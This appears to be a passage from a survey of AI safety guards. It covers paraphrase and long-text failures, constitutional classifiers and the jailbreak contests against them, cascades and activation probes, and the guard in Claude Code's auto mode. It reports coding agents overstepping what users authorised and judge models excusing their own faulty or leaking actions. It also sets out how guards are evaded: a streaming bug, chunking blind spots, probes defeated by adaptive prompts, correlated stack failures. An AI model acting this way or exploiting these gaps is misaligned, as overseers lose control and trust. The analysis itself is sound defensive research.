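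Pinneri and Louizos then trained six guards to give all paraphrases of a response similar scores. Flip rates, averaged over three levels of confidence, fell from 28–51% to 7–25%, and accuracy on a standard benchmark stayed the same or rose slightly. The improvement only partly carried over to unfamiliar styles such as legal language or pirate talk. The larger Granite Guardian did worse on responses rewritten in these styles, reversing 27% of its confident "safe" verdicts after the training, up from 19% before.

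### Violations buried in long text

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short harmful passages inside harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 guard configurations. As the total length grew from 256 to 32,768 words, average recall fell from 76% to 25%, while the false alarm rate hardly changed. WildGuard's recall fell from 86% to almost zero. gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of gpt-oss-20b that OpenAI adapted to work as a guard, was the most stable, with recall falling from 84% to 69%.

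When Chen and colleagues filled the same space with copies of the harmful passage, recall fell only from 85% to 68%, so length itself was not the main cause. In six guards they examined internally, the harmful passage received a smaller share of the model's attention as the harmless text grew, and the score for "unsafe" also fell. This may explain why extra passages had less effect in tests by She and colleagues, who used at most ten and put them in the prompt, not in the answer the guard had to judge.

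Guards found harmful passages more often near the beginning or end of a text than in the middle. At 16,384 words, recall differed by 31 points for prompts and 18 for responses. Lek and colleagues also found position effects, but several guards in their test did worst when the decisive words came early in a long prompt.

Four of the guards that Chen and colleagues tested also gave unreadable verdicts on 6.5% to 40% of the longest texts. A program that treats an unreadable verdict as approval, as Gemini CLI's policy check did, would release those texts.

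The most effective remedy was to split the text into chunks of 64 to 512 words, check each chunk separately and flag the whole text if any chunk failed. This raised the average score of six guards across five benchmarks from 62 to 84 (F1 on some benchmarks, recall on others). Most of the gain came from guards that had performed poorly on long text. NemotronGuard V3 gained 40 points, while Qwen3Guard gained less than two and PolyGuard did not improve.

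False alarms add up across chunks, as they do when a guard checks a summary claim by claim. A text of 32,768 words makes 128 chunks of 256 words. If each harmless chunk had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, the guard would flag 72% of harmless texts of that length. The main benchmark probably understates this problem, because Chen and colleagues had removed every filler passage that any of a set of guards flagged. The method still raised F1 by 12 to 24 points when they used chat logs, code or Chinese text as filler. Chunking also works only for violations that fit inside one chunk. It would miss personal details that are far apart and identify someone only in combination.

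### A sharp fall on new prompts

A guard's accuracy can also drop on new kinds of text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but it was right on 91.0% of the public prompts and only 33.8% of the new ones.

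Accuracy is a misleading measure here because the two groups contain different proportions of harmful prompts. By Young's labels, a guard should flag 800 of the 1,300 public prompts and 135 of the 145 new ones. A guard that flagged nothing would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones without getting any worse at detecting harm. Young's totals give narrow ranges for the share of harmful prompts that each guard caught:

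| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard did detect far less on the new prompts, but Llama Guard 3's 26-point drop is almost entirely due to the different mix of prompts.

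Young suggests that the public prompts may have been in some guards' training data, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. An audit did find this kind of contamination in a Polish guard, whose training data contained 899 of a benchmark's 900 test items (*Baszta*, 2026). Nobody has published a similar audit of Qwen3Guard's training data for Young's public prompts.

The new prompts are also a different kind of test. Many place a request in a plausible professional setting, and some of the labels are debatable. The published examples include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed and a plea for a refund after the return period. There is little reason for a guard trained to detect dangerous content to block either. Greater difficulty may not be the whole explanation, though, because Llama Guard 3 caught about the same share of both groups. This is weak evidence,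 since Llama Guard 3 caught so few prompts in either group.

A guard can also learn the habits of particular datasets without having seen the test items. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained a simple classifier to detect malicious prompts from a Llama model's internal activations. On separate test prompts from the datasets used in training, it ranked a malicious prompt above a harmless one 99.7% of the time. When the researchers left whole datasets out of training and tested on those, the figure was 91.2%. Separating contamination from the other explanations would require new prompts that match the public ones in style and difficulty, which Young did not write.

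Young also found that smaller guards were more accurate than larger ones from the same family. Llama Guard 3 had an accuracy of 59.9% with 1 billion parameters and 48.4% with 8 billion, but the smaller version wrongly flagged 36% of harmless prompts and the larger one only 3%. Their balanced accuracies were nearly equal, at 61% and 60%. ShieldGemma's 2-billion-parameter version also had a higher balanced accuracy than the 9-billion one, at 70% and 64%. Lek and colleagues found the reverse on their benchmarks, where the smaller ShieldGemma had an average F1 of 35% and the larger one 75%. The guard's instructions may explain part of this disagreement. When Young ran the smaller ShieldGemma on the same 1,445 prompts with seven prompt templates, its accuracy ranged from 49% to 69%.

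## Guards tested by people trying to defeat them: Constitutional Classifiers

The reversed verdicts and missed passages in the previous section occurred when no one was trying to defeat the guards. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have to work against people who search for outputs the classifiers get wrong. The classifiers check the postcondition that Claude's reply gives no serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

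Anthropic tests mainly for what it calls a universal jailbreak, a single way of evading the guards that works on nearly every forbidden question in a subject. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) consider this the main danger because a non-expert building a weapon would need detailed answers to many questions and could not tell which answers were wrong.

### From written rules to training data

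The constitution lists, in ordinary language, the kinds of content that are forbidden and allowed. For chemical weapons, forbidden content includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while allowed content includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. Without the list of allowed content, the guards would learn to block chemistry in general.

A version of Claude that was not trained to refuse writes requests that cover every category, then writes harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model removes the cases in which the first model refused anyway. Anthropic then has models create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them, and rewriting them in the style of known evasion attempts. It also adds harmless text from contractors. Language models trained on this data serve as two guards, one for the user's request and one for Claude's reply.

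When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting to collect real ones, though it must still retrain the guards. The guards need less computation than judges built on a larger model, and they stopped more evasion attempts in Anthropic's tests.

### Scoring a reply while Claude writes it

Users see Claude's reply as Claude writes it, so a guard that waited for the end would either delay the reply or act too late. The output classifier therefore estimates, after every token, the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the program stops the reply.

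Each training example has one label for the whole reply, and the classifier learns to predict that label from every opening portion of it. At token t, Sharma and colleagues train it on a blend of two quantities:

p_t = (1 − ω) s_t + ω max(s_1, …, s_t)

Here s_t is the score at token t, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. The maximum reflects how the program uses the scores, since one high score ends the reply even if later ones would have been low. But if training used only the maximum from the start, only the highest-scoring token would contribute to learning, and training could be unstable.

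Suppose the scores for a harmless chemistry answer peak at 0.4 and those for a harmful one at 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 separates the two, 0.3 stops both and 0.8 passes both. In real traffic the peaks of harmless and harmful replies overlap, so a lower threshold stops more harmful replies but also more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two guards and kept the pair that stopped the most evasion attempts within fixed limits on false alarms. For example, false alarms could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on a public set of longer chatbot conversations.

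### The bounty and the public challenge

Anthropic first tested a prototype that covered all four kinds of weapon. It invited 405 people to a contest, and 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a way to make Claude answer ten forbidden questions. A model graded each answer against a list of expected details, and an answer counted if it earned at least half the average score of an unrestricted Claude.

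None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, although nine succeeded on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. They attribute much of the success in the best reports to weaknesses in the grading, so these counts probably overstate how much useful information got through.

The prototype was far too strict to deploy, however. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service.

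To make a usable version, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and built the guards from a smaller model. Guarding only against chemical weapons, this version added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. It refused an additional 19 of the 5,000 real conversations tested (0.38%), too few to distinguish from chance. When the constitution covered all four kinds of weapon, the improved method had a false alarm rate of about 1.74%. In an automated test on chemical weapons, the guards reduced the success rate of synthetic evasion attempts from 86% to 4.4%.

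In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the results:

| | Invited contest | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| People who got answers to all of them | 0 | 4 |
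| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, and 1 borderline case |

Four people passed all eight levels, all of them in the last two days of the week-long challenge. Participants had two advantages over a real attacker. An automated grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the guards unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could watch for accounts that repeatedly set them off and retrain the guards. Even so, the challenge shows that one group of testers failing to defeat the guards is weak evidence that the next group will fail.

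One attack reported in the invited contest first looked like a universal jailbreak but turned out to exploit a programming error. The program went on to release up to 128 more tokens after the guard flagged a reply. The guard's verdict was correct, but the system still failed, as did the browser agent that never read its guard's denial.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each guard contributed, using a random tenth of the prompts from the contest. These prompts succeeded 14% of the time when Claude had only its own training to resist them. Adding the input guard reduced this to 2%, and then adding the output guard reduced it to 0.5%. The output guard stopped about three-quarters of the successes that the input guard allowed. But people had written these prompts against the complete system. If they had faced only the input guard, they would have adapted to it, and more than 2% of their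 prompts might have succeeded.

### Judging the reply together with the request

The meaning of a reply can depend on the request, so a guard given only the reply may lack the information to judge it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two separate guards with an exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then judges each part of the reply in the context of the conversation.

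Context can also mislead a guard. Lek and colleagues found that several guards raised more false alarms on safe responses when the prompt was unsafe. To limit overall refusals, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that each of the two systems refused 0.1% of a public set of chats. That overall rate doesn't show how often the systems refuse safe replies to alarming requests, because these are rare in ordinary chats.

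The exchange classifier cost 50% more than the earlier pair because it used a larger model to check the reply. To save money, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper guard in front of an expensive one. The cheap guard checks everything, and the expensive one checks only what the cheap one flags. The program blocks a reply only if the expensive guard also flags it, so the cheap guard can raise many false alarms without causing many refusals.

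This arrangement, a cascade, affects errors differently from a stack in which either guard can block. Suppose the cheap guard misses 1% of violations and flags 10% of acceptable replies, the expensive guard misses 5% and flags 1%, and their errors are independent:

| Arrangement | Violations passed | Acceptable replies blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive guard alone | 5% | 1% |
| Cascade, in which both must flag | 6% | 0.1% |
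| Stack, in which either can block | 0.05% | 10.9% |

A cascade saves computation and reduces false alarms, but it can't catch more violations than its second guard would catch alone. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first guard used a third as much computation as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much computation as running the second guard on all traffic.

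### Reading the guarded model's activations

The first check in the final version is a linear probe, which takes even less computation. While Claude processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Because the activations already exist, the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard with 4 billion parameters.

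A single odd token could set off such a probe, so training averages the scores over 16 consecutive tokens. It also gives the most weight to the tokens the probe scores as most harmful. The label covers the whole reply, so without this weighting the probe would have to give a high score to the harmless opening of every harmful reply.

In the production system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier, which Anthropic trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both:

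final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

This makes the system less independent of the guarded model in one respect. The earlier guards read only text, whereas the probe reads Claude's activations as it processes that text. If Claude doesn't recognise that a request is dangerous, its activations may contain little sign of the danger. Anything that changes how Claude processes a request also changes the probe's input. If the probe's score stays low, the exchange never reaches the separate classifier, so a violation can pass if Claude and the probe both miss it.

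The probe and the Haiku classifier may nevertheless be more independent of each other than two separate classifiers are. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human tests, their scores correlated less than those of two separate classifiers, and combining them stopped more evasion attempts than combining the two classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same exchanges they used to compare the combinations, so those results are somewhat optimistic, although equal weights worked almost as well.

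Low correlation between the probe and a classifier does not show that the probe is independent of Claude. To test that, Anthropic would need to compare how often the probe misses harmful requests that Claude recognises as harmful with how often it misses those that Claude does not. The published comparison covers only the guards. It also used a fixed collection of past attempts, so nobody had adapted them to the probe.

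### How the successor performed

People tested each of the four systems with eight forbidden questions, although Anthropic replaced four of the questions for the last two systems. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability when one method got answers to more than five questions and each answer scored at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's.

| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused | Cost relative to first generation |
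|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Production system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The production system used about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and a twenty-ninth as much as the first generation.

The evidence on refusals is more mixed. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the first-generation system had a rate of only 0.073%. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Anthropic measured the 0.05% in December 2025 by running the guards on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. That rate is one alarm per 2,000 exchanges, and most of these alarms may be false. If one exchange in 100,000 were a violation, at most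 2% of the alarms would be correct.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. The rate of 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries is about a quarter of the first generation's 0.019, but it is based on a single finding. If both systems had the same underlying rate, the production system would account for at most one of their 14 combined findings about 15% of the time. Pooling all three newer systems gives stronger evidence of improvement, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries compared with the first generation's 13 in 695,000. Anthropic changed the rewards and some of the questions between tests, so the rates are not strictly comparable.

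A vulnerability rate also differs from a miss rate because it measures how often people's searches for a way past the guard succeed. People can reuse a successful method until Anthropic closes the gap. The rate depends on who is searching. No participant in the contest for the cascade of two classifiers found a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the contest found some with considerable effort and automated tools.

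### Safety margins in Claude Fable

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model as Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners and, with stronger guards, as Claude Fable 5 for everyone. Fable 5's guards cover cyberattacks as well as biology. They are again separate classifiers, but when they block a request, the program sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, far below Mythos 5.

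According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the guards to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. This amounts to a low threshold for blocking. Someone who evades the guard may then get answers only to requests inside the margin, which Anthropic would not regard as dangerous.

Within days, a dispute arose over whether such a case counts as a failure. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its guards should have kept it from finding. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models for more than two weeks. Anthropic said that the result fell within a borderline area and that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic also disputed another claimed jailbreak. The Amazon result violates a postcondition that Fable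 does nothing on the blocked list, but by Anthropic's account it doesn't violate a postcondition that Fable gives attackers no help beyond what weaker models can give. Testers have to choose between such definitions before they can interpret a result.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. That figure does not estimate the miss rate on new techniques. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Before the launch, a contest of over 1,000 hours and later tests by outside organisations had produced no universal jailbreak, according to a company statement quoted by ITPro.

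Since then, Anthropic has tried to reduce false alarms. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocks by about 85%, while still blocking fields such as virology and toxicology. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 stated that the new model's cybersecurity guards raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, another current model. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks. It had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.

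Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, the difference between their scores shows how much the guards lower performance. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, Paddo (2026) points to a gap of 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributes the gap to cybersecurity guards that intervened in tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A refusal rate of a fraction of a percent across all traffic can thus hide a much larger effect on one kind of user. The guards remain in the newest version, from November, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as having strong safeguards in both fields.

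### Three questions about a set of guards

Anthropic combines several guards in the hope that one will stop what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, distinguish three questions about such combinations:

1. Can an adversary obtain the same forbidden behaviours past each guard?
2. Do the guards fail on the same input?
3. What gets past the assembled stack?

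For each of 100 forbidden requests, an adversary might find one prompt that gets past guard A and a different prompt that gets past guard B. Both guards can then be bypassed on all 100 requests, but each guard might block every prompt written for the other, so that they never fail on the same input. These results don't show whether the adversary could write new prompts that pass both. Testing that requires an attack on the whole stack, because an adversary will adapt to the combination and because some safeguards change the text that later ones receive.

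Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards: two filters for unusual text, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, two linear probes, an added instruction to refuse harmful requests, and a procedure that answers several altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote. The guarded models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b, date from 2023 and have only 7 billion parameters. The results may not apply to current models or commercial guards.

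Two automated adversaries each made 300 attempts against every safeguard on Vicuna. The table shows how many attempts produced a harmful answer:

| Safeguard | First adversary | Second adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Added instruction | 75% | 7% |
| Majority vote | 65% | 19% |

The guard model was the only safeguard that helped much against the first adversary, letting through 3% of its attempts. It let through 19% of the second adversary's attempts, although that adversary tried only a thirtieth as many prompts per request. Against the second adversary, the guard was barely better than no safeguard, and the added instruction, which was useless against the first, worked best. An operator who had tested with only one adversary would therefore have picked the wrong safeguard for the other. The comparison with no safeguard slightly understates the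 guard's benefit, because searches against a safeguard started from the results of the unguarded search.

The safeguards appeared to fail on similar behaviours, mostly because some forbidden behaviours were easier to obtain from Vicuna than others. For pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two independent runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a similar correlation of 0.62.

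For the second question, every safeguard received the same 800 adversarial prompts. If two guards pass shares p₁ and p₂ of the violations and their failures have correlation ρ, the share that both pass is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two guards that each pass 10% of prompts would together pass 1% if their failures were independent, but 5.5% if the correlation between their failures (ρ) were 0.5. In the experiment, one filter and one probe had a correlation of 1 because both were inactive and blocked no prompts. That correlation doesn't indicate whether their methods share a weakness.

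The better of the two probes blocked 89 of 100 harmful requests in their plain form, but none of the 300 prompts that the first adversary had adapted to it. This shows that a probe can do well on ordinary harmful requests and fail completely against an adversary who can test candidate prompts on it. The result can't be used to estimate the miss rate of Anthropic's probe, which reads more layers of a far more capable model and works together with a classifier.

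The combined safeguards did worse than the separate tests suggested. Without the guard model, the other six together let through 57% of attempts, compared with the 47% predicted by counting only behaviours that had got past each of the six separately. With the guard model, the full stack let through about 2%, statistically indistinguishable from the 3% for the guard model alone.

Adding safeguards made Vicuna refuse more harmless requests. It refused 8 of 100 by itself, 26 with the guard model, and 83 with all seven safeguards, including 23 that no single safeguard had caused it to refuse. The same setup refused 398 of a second set of 400 harmless requests.

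## A guard from the same family as the model it checks

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a Claude model that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It originally asked the user before each edit or command, and users approved 93% of these requests. In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which another Claude model approves or blocks the agent's next action in the user's place. Because the guard and the guarded model have the same developer, they may share blind spots. Anthropic published the guard's miss rate on the guarded model's own errors, which developers rarely do.

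### The condition and the two stages

The postcondition is that an action stays within what the user authorised, not merely that it serves the user's goal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only local copies. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic tuned the guard mainly to catch honest mistakes and this kind of behaviour, which it calls overeager.

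The program allows tools that only read or search, and edits inside the project folder, without sending them to the guard. The user can review those edits later. The program sends shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project to the guard, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch. The guard's prompt lists more than 20 kinds of action to block, some exceptions, and the servers and repositories to treat as trusted. Users can edit all three lists.

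The guard first answers with a single token, block or allow, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it answers "block", the same model rereads the material, reasons about it and gives a final verdict. Like the cascade in Constitutional Classifiers, this second check removes false alarms but can't catch anything the first allowed. The agent receives the reason for a block and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program prompts the user, which limits how often the agent can retry.

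### What the guard sees

The guard reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. The program removes everything the agent wrote about those commands, because an agent might claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and the guard might believe it. The program also removes the agent's tool results, since files and web pages can contain planted instructions.

When Anthropic tried other arrangements, the guard did worse on cases of overstepping if it also read the agent's explanations and the tool results. When it read only the commands, it had the lowest miss rate but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Under the chosen arrangement, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the guard can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

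Anthropic has since given the guard more facts about the environment. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the guard now receives information about the state of the repository before a command that could discard work, and about whether an upload's destination is public. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the guard with synthetic attacks, changes of this kind lowered the miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%.

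Withholding the agent's explanations from the guard keeps the agent from persuading it to accept a mistake, but the two models can still make the same mistake independently because both interpret the user's words. If both take "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite shared history, the guard will agree with the agent even without seeing its explanation.

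### The miss rate on the agent's own errors

Anthropic measured the guard on three sets of actions:

| | Ordinary actions by employees' agents | Real cases of overstepping | Synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| Error measured | False alarms | Misses | Misses |
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. A miss rate of 17% corresponds to about nine of them. One way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate p that lies close enough to the observed rate p̂ to satisfy

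|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The observed rate of 9 in 52 has a 95% interval of 9% to 30%. The false alarm rate, based on about 40 alarms in 10,000 actions, has a 95% interval of 0.3% to 0.5%.

The true miss rate may be higher than this suggests. Anthropic used the same set of cases to tune the quick check and to choose what the guard reads, so the guard may do worse on new cases. The set also contains only oversteps that somebody noticed.

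The guard misses real oversteps three times as often as synthetic leaks, a difference too large to attribute to chance. This fits the concern that a model's own errors are harder to catch than planted ones, but the two sets also contain different kinds of violation. Users seldom authorise sending passwords to an unknown server, but deciding whether "clean up" covers a deletion takes interpretation. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. In more than half of the misses, the quick check flagged the action and the second stage then allowed it.

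*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, with authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. The guard and the agent both ran on Sonnet 4.6. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones. The counts imply that 51 of the unauthorised actions never reached the guard because the program allowed them automatically. The guard missed 64 of the 91 that did reach it (70%). These rates don't apply to everyday use, where requests are usually clearer. Claude Opus labelled the actions as authorised or unauthorised, and it may have interpreted the requests the same way the guard did, although people verified its judgments.

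The human reviewers whom auto mode replaces can do much worse. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Requiring both approvals would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%, because the testers caught just six of the commands that auto mode missed. They might have been more careful on their own projects, however. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, but still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

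### Why a judge might prefer its own work

Anthropic did not report how a guard from another developer would do on the 52 cases, but research on models that score their own answers gives some indirect evidence. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 favoured their own summaries over those of other models and people. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text better or worse, the strength of the preference changed accordingly, which suggested that models favour text because they recognise it as theirs.

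A judge may also score its own answer higher because the answer is better, or because the judge lacks the knowledge to see what is wrong with it. Early measurements could not separate these explanations from bias. As Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Play Favorites*, a judge that scores its own answers highest may have written the best ones. If it scores them higher than a human does, it may be lenient with everyone.

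A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation on mathematics, general-knowledge and programming questions with known answers. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B's preference for its own answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer to one of these problems was wrong, the model still preferred it 86% of the time.

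Both figures can be true because the model usually had the correct answer. The 86% is more relevant to a guard because it is analogous to a miss rate on the model's own errors. However, it comes from a choice between two answers, while a guard normally judges one output by itself.

A judge may choose its own wrong answer because it lacks the knowledge to spot the error, rather than because it favours itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. A judge that favours itself should choose the replacement less often than its own answer. Across 37,448 comparisons, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained after the replacement, so 10.4% depended on the answer being the judge's own.

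Individual models differ widely from the average. On mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-72B had answered wrongly, it assigned an average probability of 54% to its own answer being the better one, compared with 34% for other models' wrong answers. That is a substantial bias, but it is based on only 20 problems. Llama 3.1 70B rated its own wrong answers slightly lower than those of other models.

A model that doesn't favour its own answers can still be poor at catching its own mistakes. Suppose a model can solve 90% of a set of questions. As a judge, it misses 10% of wrong answers to questions it can solve and 50% of wrong answers to questions it can't, whoever wrote them. On a test set with wrong answers spread evenly over the questions, its miss rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%. But its own wrong answers are all to questions it can't solve, so its miss rate on those is 50%.

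Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models judge answers to reading-comprehension questions. Replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise it as its own and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. The same changes had much less effect when a third model judged the answers, so lower answer quality can't be the main reason.

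Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase the competing answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected the preference to weaken further, but it grew stronger. With no difference in style left, the judge chose the answer it rated as correct. Style therefore influences the verdict, but removing style differences does not fix the judge's error about which answer is correct. In the replacement test by Roytburg and colleagues, two of three models showed no favouritism on the same kind of reading questions, so the effect of style is not universal.

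Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style from the start by having ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored one another's choices without knowing who had made them. A simple program could tell which model had made the choices 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. Seven of the ten judges gave their own choices higher average scores. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that put over 80% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. After these changes, the average difference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale.

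### Telling the judge, or letting it see

Chae and colleagues also told the judges which model had made each choice, sometimes falsely. Judges scored a choice 0.43 points higher on average when told it was their own than when told it was another model's, regardless of which model had made it. Claude Opus 4.7 gave higher scores to work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 gave lower scores to work labelled as another model's. On research proposals, the same labels changed the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

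A judge can also infer authorship from the layout of the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate code and other actions in three settings. In the first, the action appeared in a new conversation, supplied by the user. In the second, the action was the model's own previous turn, followed by a request to rate it. In the third, the model produced the action and rated it in the same reply.

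For code that had to pass a set of tests, they measured how often a randomly chosen correct solution received a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one:

| Where the judge sees the code | Its own code | Another model's code |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 99% | – |
| Its own previous turn | 92% | 99% |
| The same reply as the rating | 89% | 99% |

The loss came mostly from higher ratings for faulty code. In another test, planted instructions had induced security flaws in the code, and the change of layout made one approval five times as likely. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was in its own earlier turn.

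The last column of the table matters for testing a guard because developers usually test with a fixed collection of examples from other sources, and the layout made no difference with those. A developer could therefore measure 99% before release and get 89% in use.

Simply stating who wrote the code had little effect in this study, typically less than half a point out of ten. Chae and colleagues found a label effect of similar relative size. Their shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and half a point is about 5% of a ten-point one. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* reports that Claude and OpenAI's Codex did not rate code higher when it carried their own company's label.

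Anthropic ran a similar test for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line. Claude models graded the safety of an agent's actions after reading that either Claude or another company's model had produced them. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured actions attributed to Claude by less than 0.2 points out of ten. Sonnet 4.6, which auto mode used at launch, showed noticeable favouritism in three of four versions of the test.

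Auto mode avoids the worst of these layouts because the guard judges the action under a separate prompt. Khullar and colleagues recommend a new context for this reason. Asking the agent a follow-up question takes less computation, since the computer can reuse its processing of the conversation so far, but the action then appears in the judge's own earlier turn.

More reasoning is a less dependable remedy. Chen and colleagues found that models chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning had inconsistent effects on the part of the preference specific to the judge's own answers, and increased it in some Qwen models. In the tests by Khullar and colleagues, a larger reasoning budget had no consistent effect.

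### The case for using the same model

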